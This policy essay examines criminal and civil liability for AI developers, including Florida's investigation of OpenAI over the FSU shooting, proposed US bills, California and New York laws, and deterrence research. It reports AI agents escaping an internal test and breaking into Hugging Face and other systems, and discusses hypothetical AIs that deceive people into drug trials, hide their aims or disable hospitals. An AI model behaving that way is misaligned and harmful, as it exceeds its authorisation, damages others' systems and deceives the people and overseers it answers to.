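National prosecutors do not need a war or an attack on civilians to investigate an AI developer, and in Florida they have begun investigating OpenAI. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have charged the company or anyone who works there. American lawmakers have proposed new criminal offences for developers, but none has become law. California and New York have laws on the most advanced models, but these rely on civil penalties.

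### The shooting at Florida State University

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded at least five more at the student union of Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged a student, Phoenix Ikner, with two murders and seven attempted murders, and are seeking the death penalty. His trial was due to start in October 2026 but will now start on 8 June 2027, according to WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*, because the defence still has work to do on matters including his mental state.

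More than 200 AI messages are in evidence in that case. The Florida Attorney General's Office describes them in its *Complaint* (2026), which opened a separate civil suit against OpenAI. It alleges that Ikner asked ChatGPT how many victims a shooting would need to attract national attention, when the student union was busiest, what would happen if there was a mass shooting at the university and, minutes before the attack, how to operate the gun. ChatGPT answered these questions.

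Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation of OpenAI on 9 April 2026 and made it a criminal investigation on 21 April. He said his prosecutors would charge ChatGPT with murder if it were a person. Later that month he widened the investigation to include the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, because the suspect had allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body.

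OpenAI denies responsibility for the shooting. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online and did not encourage anything illegal. The company says that after learning of the attack, it found an account believed to be Ikner's and gave the information to the police.

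The state's subpoenas, set out in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), demanded:

- all policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police;
- charts of OpenAI's executives and senior managers on three dates, including the day of the shooting;
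- a list of everyone working on ChatGPT on those dates, with their roles;
- the company's public statements about the shooting.

These documents would show how OpenAI handled threats in general and who was in charge. The list does not include internal messages about Ikner's account, which would be much better evidence of whether any employee knew what he was planning.

### What prosecutors would have to prove

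Uthmeier's main theory is that OpenAI aided the murders. Under Florida law, someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who carries it out. But the state's standard jury instructions require the helper to have had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done", which is harder to prove than knowledge. A gun dealer who suspects that a customer is planning a robbery, and sells the gun only for the money, would probably not meet the test.

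The comparison with a human adviser is therefore weaker than Uthmeier suggests. A librarian who told Ikner when the student union was busy, without knowing why he asked, would have committed no crime. Someone who had read the whole conversation might well have become suspicious, but prosecutors would still have to show that this person wanted the shooting to happen. Prosecutors would need to show that someone who works at OpenAI had a guilty mind, because ChatGPT is neither a person whose intent a court could assess nor an employee whose crime would count as the company's under the usual American rule.

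In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about a terrorist attack in Istanbul, the US Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view of aiding. A victim's family argued that social media companies had helped Islamic State by letting its supporters use their platforms. The court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had offered the group the same service as everyone else and had not consciously taken part in the attack. OpenAI could make the same argument. Florida could reply that ChatGPT wrote answers to Ikner's own questions, which is closer to individual advice than hosting a video is. This matters for whether the answers helped him, but it does not show that anyone at OpenAI intended to help.

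Manslaughter by culpable negligence would suit the evidence better. Florida's jury instructions define culpable negligence as conduct that the defendant knew, or reasonably should have known, was likely to cause death or great bodily injury, and that showed utter disregard for other people's safety. Prosecutors could rely on warnings from staff, earlier cases of violent users and the lack of a system for alerting the police, without having to show that anyone at OpenAI knew about Ikner. They would still have to show that OpenAI's failings caused the deaths, and the defence would answer that Ikner chose to shoot and could have found the same facts with a search engine.

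Uthmeier has not settled on one standard. He told reporters in April that investigators would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". "Knew" suggests a crime that requires knowledge, while "should have done" suggests negligence. He also complained in September that OpenAI had not alerted the police to Ikner's questions. Failing to act is normally a crime only if the law required action, and Florida has no general duty to report what a stranger might do.

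Florida prosecutors have charged a company with murder before. In 1999 they charged SabreTech, an aircraft maintenance firm, with 110 counts of third-degree murder and 110 of manslaughter, one of each for every person killed when a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Everglades in 1996. SabreTech's workers had prepared oxygen generators for shipment without safety caps, and the generators fed a fire in the hold. Prosecutors dropped the homicide charges in 2001, and the firm pleaded no contest to mishandling hazardous waste and agreed to donate $500,000. The case against OpenAI looks harder because it involves deliberate killing by someone else, which the SabreTech case did not.

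### The civil suit and the request to halt new models

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state makes ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation as well as damages. In the complaint, Florida accuses Altman personally of "reckless and willful conduct" and alleges that he chose which features went into production. Proof that he was reckless would not make him guilty of aiding a murder, though it could support a manslaughter charge.

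OpenAI's side got the case moved to federal court, but a federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Uthmeier requested a temporary injunction. According to Stan (2026) in *Stop calling it safe*, the injunction would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and require it to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. OpenAI would also have to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and prevent the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

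The state argued that OpenAI's leaders had already endorsed restrictions by calling for AI development to slow down. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the state wrote in its motion. OpenAI had recently announced a pause in training its most capable models, which lasted until 1 October. The company said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (quoted in Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

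An injunction would not require proof that anyone intended the shooting. It could also lead to punishment more quickly than a prosecution, because a court can fine a company for contempt and jail its executives if the company defies an order. But a state judge would have to decide which guardrails are adequate for a model that OpenAI is building in California. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December.

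Victims and their families have brought their own suits in federal court. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss three of them. It argues, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. It has also invoked the constitutional right to free speech, and could do the same against criminal charges. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that this right did not prevent families from suing the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help murderers, a concession OpenAI has not made.

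### Florida's proposed corporate offence

On 8 September 2026, Uthmeier proposed a law that would make it easier to prosecute companies like OpenAI. It would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI system that participates in a crime. A company would also be covered if it had "practical control" over how the system was designed, trained or released, or over its safety settings. The company could face heavy fines, payments to victims and a court-appointed monitor, and a conviction could lead to the suspension of its business in Florida.

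There was no bill yet, and The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) noted that Uthmeier's office had not specified what knowledge, intent or involvement prosecutors would have to prove. A law that required proof that the company intended the crime would add little to the existing rule on aiding. But if prosecutors did not have to prove anything about the company's state of mind, a developer could be guilty because one of its hundreds of millions of users had lied to get past good safeguards.

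The law's scope also depends heavily on the meaning of "participates". A chatbot that plans an attack step by step clearly participates in it, but one that gives a building's opening hours might not. In the pathogen case, where a terrorist group uses a model to start an epidemic, the developer might be liable even if its board had estimated the chance of such an attack at 1%. The law would not cover the blackout case, where a model disables hospitals without anyone instructing it to, unless the law's text treated the model's own actions as a crime.

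Uthmeier accepts that the state cannot imprison a company. In Perry (2026), *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, he says his office is looking at how aware executives were of the crimes and how involved they were. But the penalties he has described all apply to the company, so prosecutors would still need existing law to charge an executive. The legislature will not consider a bill before its regular session in March 2027 unless someone calls a special session, according to *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes* (2026).

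### The Hawley-Murphy bill on hacking by AI agents

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a federal bill that would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 1 October 2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by running code and using websites.

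The bill came after a series of break-ins by OpenAI's agents. Florida's injunction request lists several, including a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, and attempted hacks of US government websites. An agent also got into an Australian government portal for health statistics. Walker and Lotz add that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by models. Most of those they had examined had caused no known harm outside the companies.

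Existing law deals badly with AI agents that break into computers without being told to. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, mostly punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Suppose a software company rents an AI agent to find faults in its own network, and the agent breaks into a supplier's network to look for a useful password. The company did not ask for the break-in, and the agent's developer did not know about it. Prosecutors might find nobody who intended the access, although a human contractor who did the same thing would be guilty.

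Making both the operator and the developer liable would fill that gap, but it is unclear what mental element the criminal part of the bill requires. Under a recklessness standard, a developer would be liable if it released an agent after tests had shown repeated break-ins, but not if the agent did something that careful testing had missed. Under strict liability, the developer would be liable in both cases. With either standard, the bill comes closer than any other American proposal to covering the blackout case, because disabling hospitals and power grids would normally involve hacking.

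### Twenty years for building superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would punish development itself. It would ban superintelligent AI, temporarily pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department to oversee the technology. Developers who violated the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*, which compares this to the sentence for illegally developing a nuclear weapon.

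Neither the Sanders bill nor the hypothetical offence of reckless AI endangerment, modelled on ecocide, requires that harm occur. To prove reckless endangerment, prosecutors would have to show that the executives knew mass casualties were substantially likely. Under the Sanders bill, they would only have to show that the accused had built something the law prohibits, so they would not have to argue about whether the risk was 1% or 20%.

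The difficulty then lies in defining what is prohibited. The bill also outlaws systems with certain "precursor" traits, and the magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. Developers may not know before training whether a model will have a given trait, and may disagree with the government's testers afterwards.

American courts would probably protect someone who honestly did not know that a model had the traits that made it illegal. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court considered a law that punished possession of an unregistered machine gun with up to ten years in prison, without specifying what the owner had to know. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove the owner knew the gun could fire automatically, partly because the sentence was so severe. By the same reasoning, a court might require proof that an engineer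 facing 20 years in prison knew about the model's illegal traits. An engineer who built one component would often have a better defence than an executive who had seen all the test results.

The bill has little chance of passing soon. Its sponsors belong to the minority that wants a general ban, and President Trump opposes strict regulation of AI. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

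### Civil penalties in California and New York

California's SB 53 penalises false statements about catastrophic risk, as well as breaches of its rules on safety frameworks and incident reports. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

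New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes the same approach. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and face civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Negotiations with the governor removed the ban and lowered the penalties.

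Neither law makes it an offence to cause a catastrophe. A developer that published a weak framework, followed it fully and reported the disaster on time could owe nothing under either law, even if 100,000 people died, while one that missed the deadline for reporting an incident that hurt nobody could owe $1 million. This makes sense for laws meant to inform the authorities, but it leaves punishment for the deaths to general criminal law, such as manslaughter.

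California considered criminal liability for AI developers in Senate Bill 1047, the failed predecessor to SB 53. The original text would have required developers to certify their safety measures under penalty of perjury, making it a crime to lie about safety but not to neglect it. Legislators removed that provision in August 2024, and the governor vetoed the bill the following month.

These laws could still help prosecutors, such as a Florida prosecutor trying to prove culpable negligence. A jury could compare what the developer did with a published framework, and an incident report shows when the company learned of a danger.

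### Canada, Britain and the rest of Europe

Canada has a case with stronger evidence of knowledge than Florida's. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in British Columbia. OpenAI told Canadian authorities that it had banned the suspect's account months earlier over conversations about gun violence, and that the suspect had then opened another. According to Michigan Public, the Wall Street Journal found that OpenAI's systems had flagged the posts and that staff had considered alerting the police, but the company decided against it. OpenAI has since promised to strengthen its rules for referring users to the police.

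OpenAI's staff in that case knew about a particular person and a particular kind of danger. But the manager in the pathogen case read about a definite plan and left the account open to keep a customer, while OpenAI's staff knew of worrying conversations, which are not proof of a plan, and the company closed the account. The family of a wounded victim has sued OpenAI, but Canadian prosecutors do not appear to have charged it.

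Canada's government had earlier proposed an offence that would have suited AI disasters better than anything now before the US Congress. Clause 39 of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill introduced in 2022, would have applied if:

- someone made an AI system available for use without a lawful excuse;
- they knew that its use was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm or substantial damage to property, or were reckless about whether it was;
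- its use then caused that harm or damage.

Under the bill, a company could have been fined up to 25 million Canadian dollars or 5% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, and an individual could have gone to prison for just under five years. In the pathogen case, the board that estimated a 95% chance of an attack would clearly have been guilty once the epidemic began, while the board that estimated 20% would have argued that an attack was not "likely". Neither would have been guilty if no attack had happened. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament.

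French prosecutors are investigating a chatbot's output under existing criminal law. In February 2026 they searched the Paris offices of the social network X in an investigation that covers Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI. The suspected offences include denial of crimes against humanity and complicity in distributing sexual images of children. They also summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, for voluntary interviews. X has denied wrongdoing. The investigation concerns illegal content, not deaths, but it shows that European prosecutors are willing to question the people who run an AI business.

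Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, would make it a crime to make, possess or supply an AI tool designed to generate sexual images of children, with up to five years in prison. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone had used the tool. Lawmakers can easily write such an offence because the tool has no legitimate purpose, whereas a model that could help terrorists make a pathogen is usually also useful to doctors and students.

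The European Union's AI Act relies on administrative fines, rather than criminal convictions, for the developers of general-purpose models. The fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million. That is hundreds of times the maximum penalty for a single violation in California.

### The main measures compared

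| Measure | Who is liable | For what | Mental element | Maximum penalty | Must harm occur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida proposal | Companies that own, control or distribute an AI system | The system's participation in a crime | Not specified | Fines, payments to victims, monitoring, suspension of business | A crime must occur |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Operators and developers of AI agents | Hacking by agents | Unclear | Criminal and civil liability | A hacking incident must occur |
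| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Developers who break its pauses and bans | Prohibited AI development | Unclear, but courts would probably require knowledge | 20 years in prison | No |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Breaking rules on safety frameworks, incident reports and false statements | None for most violations | Civil penalty of $1 million per violation | No |
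| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | Breaking similar rules | None for most violations | Civil penalty of $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| Canada's clause 39 (lapsed) | Anyone who makes a harmful AI system available | Serious harm or damage from its use | Knowledge or recklessness | C$25 million or 5% of revenue for companies, just under five years in prison for individuals | Yes |

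## Would criminal liability make AI developers more careful?

Criminal liability would probably make executives more careful if it punished them for skipping required safety work and inspectors were likely to catch them. A threat to punish them only after a catastrophe would do much less. Research on corporate crime provides weak evidence that punishment works on its own and somewhat better evidence that it works when combined with other measures.

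### The case for punishment

Baker (2026) argues in *On the Money* that the heads of AI companies should be held to the same standard as drunk drivers, who go to prison because they knowingly endanger other people. Baker, an economist, thinks these executives know their product is dangerous and are taking the risk for money. Baker would prefer good regulation but doesn't trust the Trump administration to provide it, and looks to state prosecutors instead. The disasters Baker describes are much smaller than extinction. An AI system might hack a city's traffic controls and cause fatal crashes, or falsify trial data so that a dangerous drug wins approval.

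Giorgos Tsetis co-founded a company that sells hair growth supplements and now invests in AI developers, including Anthropic and xAI. Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, says that being legally responsible for the supplements changed how the company worked. Tsetis argues that managers can follow a safety checklist to decide what to test, but personal liability makes them worry about what the list has missed, whereas fines on companies are "just another line item". Tsetis would punish only leaders who knowingly release dangerous systems, neglect their safety teams or hide problems, and takes no position on whether the liability should be criminal or civil. One founder's experience is weak evidence, but it carries some weight because Tsetis has invested in companies that would bear the burden.

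According to *As tech giants weigh AI decisions that could harm users*, a report by the campaign group Digital Citizens Alliance, Google and Facebook faced $25 billion in fines over a decade, while their parent companies were making $164 billion a year in profit. The fines averaged $2.5 billion a year, about 1.5% of that profit.

Supporters of punishment also value it for expressing blame, even where it deters nobody. When agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, the platform did not sue but formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, considers this a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. But damages and private deals only move money between two parties. A conviction publicly condemns what the company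 did, and a court can then order it to withdraw a model or run a compliance programme under supervision.

### What a small chance of conviction is worth

In the standard economic model of crime, a penalty deters someone if its size multiplied by its probability exceeds what they gain by offending. Suppose a developer can release a model now or spend three more months on safety tests. Skipping the tests would earn the company an extra $200 million and its chief executive an extra $5 million. The chance that a court punishes them is 2%.

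| Penalty | Expected cost | Gain from skipping the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company fine capped at $1 million, as for one violation of California's SB 53 | $20,000 | $200 million |
| Company fine of $300 million, or 3% of a $10 billion turnover | $6 million | $200 million |
| Five years in prison for the chief executive | About five weeks in prison | $5 million |

The fine would have to be $10 billion to cancel out the company's gain at these odds, and many companies could not pay that much. The American law professor John Coffee called this problem the "deterrence trap" in 1981.

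Prison avoids the trap because the company cannot serve the sentence for its chief executive. On these numbers, the threat of prison deters an executive who would give up more than $50 million to avoid a year there. A well-paid manager might do so, but a founder whose shares would gain $1 billion from releasing an AI system early would have to be willing to give up $10 billion.

The calculation leaves out arrest, legal bills and disgrace, which may frighten executives more than the sentence. It also holds only if executives think about the odds of being punished, and an executive who is sure that the model is safe doesn't expect to commit a crime.

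### The evidence on corporate crime

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), the broadest review of the evidence, found 265 eligible studies of how laws, inspections and penalties affect offending by companies and their managers. Its definition of corporate crime includes pollution, unsafe workplaces, fraud and price-fixing. The review combined comparable results into 25 averages. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant and none was large.

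Penalties alone had little correlation with better behaviour, averaging 0.083 across ten results for companies and 0.029 across eleven results for individuals, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Chance could explain both averages. When authorities used several kinds of measure together, the averages were 0.114 for companies and 0.096 for individuals, and both were statistically significant. The gap for companies is narrow, though, so this is only modest evidence that a mixture works better.

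The quality of the research is a bigger worry. Where Simpson and colleagues could compare study designs, experiments showed less deterrence than other studies, and studies of punishment that controlled for other explanations showed less than those that did not. Their category of punitive sanctions is also too broad to test the effect of the threat of prison by itself.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later meta-analysis, covered 80 results from 58 studies. It found that regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only single strategy that deterred companies, and it did so inconsistently. Combinations of strategies worked more reliably. The criminologist John Braithwaite drew a similar lesson about inspections and mixed sanctions in a comment published alongside it, *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016). However, 3ie, an organisation that grades research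 reviews, has low confidence in this meta-analysis and high confidence in the 2014 review by Simpson and colleagues.

Studies of particular industries have found better results from inspections that lead to penalties. In 2005 the economists Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that one additional water pollution fine on an American pulp or paper mill cut violations in the same state by about two-thirds over the next year, mainly because other mills took notice. In The Safety Mag's *Ontario's $500,000 safety fine will reduce workplace injuries and fatalities, says expert*, the researcher Emile Tompa said that nine studies gave strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce workplace injuries and deaths, while inspections without penalties had less effect.

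These results concern fines on employers, and there is much less research on prosecuting managers for pollution. The mills also had to report their discharges regularly, so the authorities could detect many violations, whereas an AI developer that skips a safety test leaves no comparable physical trace.

### South Korea's threat to chief executives

South Korea has come closest to testing personal liability on a large scale. Its Serious Accidents Punishment Act took effect in January 2022. The International Bar Association's *Country Updates* (2024) lists chief executives, chief safety officers and company presidents among those liable for a serious accident if the company's safety system was inadequate. They face at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $750,000), according to The Korea Times' *Ensuring workplace safety* (2024).

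Asia Business Daily's *Companies Busy 'Expanding Safety Organizations' Ahead of Serious Accident Punishment Act Enforcement* describes firms setting up or reorganising safety departments before anyone had stood trial under the Act, partly because none wanted to be the first case.

It is much harder to show that the Act saved lives. Daum's *Fewer workers die at industrial sites* reports that deaths in industrial accidents fell 7.1%, from 644 in 2022 to 598 in 2023, but that the government would not credit the Act. The government had good reason to be cautious, because the fatality rate was already falling before the Act existed. Kang (2022), in *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea*, gives rates of 15.56 per 100,000 workers in 2000 and 4.31 in 2021, which works out at an average fall of about 6% a year. The two sources count deaths differently,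 but the drop in 2023 looks much like the old trend. At the sites of the 20 largest builders, which the Act covered from the start, deaths went from 33 in 2022 to 28 and then to 35 in 2024, according to the law firm Daeryun Law. Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of the Act's effect on deaths.

The Act was also a weaker threat than it sounds. It exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees until January 2024, and those firms had accounted for 539 of the 671 workplaces with serious accidents in 2020, according to Asia Business Daily's *80% of Companies with Major Accidents Last Year Applied Legal Grace Period*. In the Act's first two years, courts convicted in all 22 cases they decided but sent chief executives to prison in only three, according to Asia Business Daily's *86% of CEOs Violating the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Receive Suspended Sentences*. At that rate, the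 AI executive's expected time in prison would fall from five weeks to five days.

### Too late, or nobody left to punish

Prosecutors usually act after the harm is done, and a severe enough AI disaster could destroy the courts that would hear the case. The threat of prison or damages would not deter an executive who thinks a new model will either succeed or cause human extinction, because the executive would not expect to be punished in either case.

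Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, which is about civil liability, describes a hypothetical AI system that has trouble recruiting volunteers for a risky drug trial and manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The case is a near miss, because the same tendency to deceive could have caused something far worse, and the lawsuit gives companies a reason to correct it early. A prosecution could give them the same reason. But the article acknowledges that a more aware system might hide its aims, so there may be no such warning. Punishing dangerous conduct before it causes harm, as drunk-driving laws do, would better address this problem.

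### Fear of writing things down

Criminal liability may lead people to stop writing memos that prosecutors could use as evidence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that AI developers already disclose too little, which makes it hard to verify safety claims or establish liability. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI published an account of what went wrong, and Anthropic searched its own test records and disclosed three intrusions it had not noticed before. Company lawyers might have advised against both if the staff involved had faced prosecution.

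Korea's workplace safety record supports the worry about concealment. *Mining Hidden Knowledge About Illegal Compensation for Occupational Injury* reports that Korea's official rate of non-fatal injuries at work was 0.53% in 2014, against an average of 2.7% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Yet Korea's death rate was the highest in the group. The most likely explanation is that employers hid injuries, since deaths are harder to hide. These figures predate the Serious Accidents Punishment Act by years. The Act seems to have led to more defensive paperwork. Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* quotes a complaint that everyone on site was preparing files to protect the chief executive.

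Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring the tests and the records, and by treating companies that report their own mistakes more leniently. American pilots who report an accidental breach of the rules to a confidential scheme within ten days normally escape a penalty, unless they committed a crime or had an accident. Slabe's proposal also gives companies a reason to keep records, because a developer would have to prove that it took reasonable precautions, which would be hard without them. An individual executive has less reason to keep records, because a test report that helps to clear the company may also show that the executive ignored it.

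### Junior staff, foreign rivals and vague rules

Prosecutors may charge whoever was nearest to an accident, as they did with the rig supervisors after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, but they can also charge employers and managers. *The Italian National Surveillance System for Occupational Injuries* examined 273 criminal judgments by Italy's supreme court about the construction industry. Employers made up 51% of the defendants and managers another 12%. But many building firms are small, and their owners are often on site. A large AI developer could appoint a safety chief with little power, who would then take the blame. An offence should therefore apply to whoever can stop a release.

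Critics also warn that work will move abroad. Asia Business Daily's *A Country That Turns Entrepreneurs into Criminals* reports that when Korea passed its Act, small firms protested that it was "like telling us not to do business in Korea". A country can weaken the incentive to leave by applying its law to every developer that offers a model there, wherever the company trained it. This works for large markets such as the United States or the European Union, because few developers would give up the customers. But it does little about a foreign developer that publishes its model for anyone to download and has no staff or property in the country.

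The most serious objection is to vague offences. Asia Business Daily reports that after three years of the Korean Act, an employers' federation counted 29 convictions in 31 cases and still complained of disputes over what the law meant and how to prove causation. Liability may also reduce other useful work. Asia Business Daily's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act Restricts Corporate ESG Investment* describes a study in which companies in accident-prone industries had significantly lower scores for environmental and social performance after the Act, which the researchers attributed to the cost of compliance. An AI developer that fears prosecution might also cancel research into dangerous abilities, even though the research would help it build safeguards.

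Limiting criminal liability to knowing misconduct, as Tsetis proposes, would protect most researchers but let careless executives escape punishment. Because experts still disagree about which precautions are reasonable, courts should reserve heavy sentences for cases where an executive knew of a serious danger.

### Harm or breach of duty?

A legislature can define the offence by the harm caused or by the failure to take care. Under Slabe's proposal, which starts with harm, prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed it, even if only internally. The company could escape conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. The offence would cover the blackout case, in which a model disables hospitals without being instructed to. Slabe prefers this approach to the law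 professor Mihailis Diamantis's idea of treating an AI system's conduct as the company's own, because under that rule good safeguards would not affect guilt.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers going further, with strict criminal liability for developers whose agents escape their control, modelled on liability for chemical leaks into waterways. But if nobody could practicably have prevented the harm, punishing a human "supplies no deterrence", according to *How to Count AIs* (2026). A developer might still respond by abandoning the activity, which would be good if the project were reckless but bad if it were valuable and well run.

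An offence based on duty punishes a developer for skipping a test, even if no harm results. American law already treats banks similarly. Willfully failing to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering is a federal crime, and that failure was central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024.

Punishing executives for skipping tests can deter them far more than punishing them only after a disaster. Suppose skipping the tests creates a 1% chance of a disaster, and prosecutors would convict the chief executive after one disaster in five. The chance of conviction is 0.2%, so a five-year sentence means less than four days in prison on average. Now suppose skipping the tests is itself a crime, inspectors discover a quarter of all skipped tests, and prosecutors win half of those cases. The chance of conviction is 12.5%, so a sentence of only six months means about 23 days on average.

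Those numbers depend on inspectors who understand the tests. An offence based on duty also does not cover a developer that completes every required test and then ignores an obvious danger. Korea's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021, English text from the Korea Legislation Research Institute) combines the two by punishing people whose breach of a safety duty causes casualties. That is fairer than punishing bad luck, but prosecutors still have to wait until someone is hurt. A sounder law for AI would set a modest penalty for the breach and a much heavier one if the executive knew of a serious danger and people died.

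### Damages, insurance and licences

Strict civil liability is better than criminal law at compensating victims. The Future of Life Institute argues that proving carelessness would be an impossible burden for victims when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. It also complains that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller businesses. But the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that, under current American law, courts are unlikely to impose strict liability if they see AI as socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). Victims would then have to prove negligence. Calo thinks negligence liability could still push developers towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior, another law professor, added that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event, for example when a self-driving car runs a red light.

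Damages are a weaker deterrent when the harm exceeds what the company owns. If an epidemic killed 100,000 people and courts valued each death at $10 million, damages would total $1 trillion. A developer with $100 billion in assets could pay only a tenth of that, and would have no greater financial reason to prevent that epidemic than to prevent one that killed 10,000.

Compulsory insurance would guarantee victims some money and give the insurer a reason to inspect the developer's safety work. It suits risks that insurers can price. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), brokers expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far, but "catastrophic risks are another story". The article favours strict, capped liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, with only the developer liable. A cap makes the risk easier to insure but leaves the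 developer with less to lose. Insurance can also make managers less careful if the insurer does not check their work or charge more for bad practice, whereas managers cannot pass a prison sentence on to an insurer.

Licensing is the only one of these tools designed to stop a dangerous release in advance. An agency can refuse permission because the evidence of safety is inadequate, without proving beyond reasonable doubt that anyone did wrong. This is a decisive advantage when the possible catastrophe is one that no company could pay for. The weakness of licensing, as Baker fears, is that the officials may be incompetent or too close to the industry. State prosecutors and juries offer some protection against that, since a federal agency cannot order them to stop. A licensing law would also need its own criminal penalties, because a developer that expected to earn billions from an unlicensed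 release might be willing to pay a fine.
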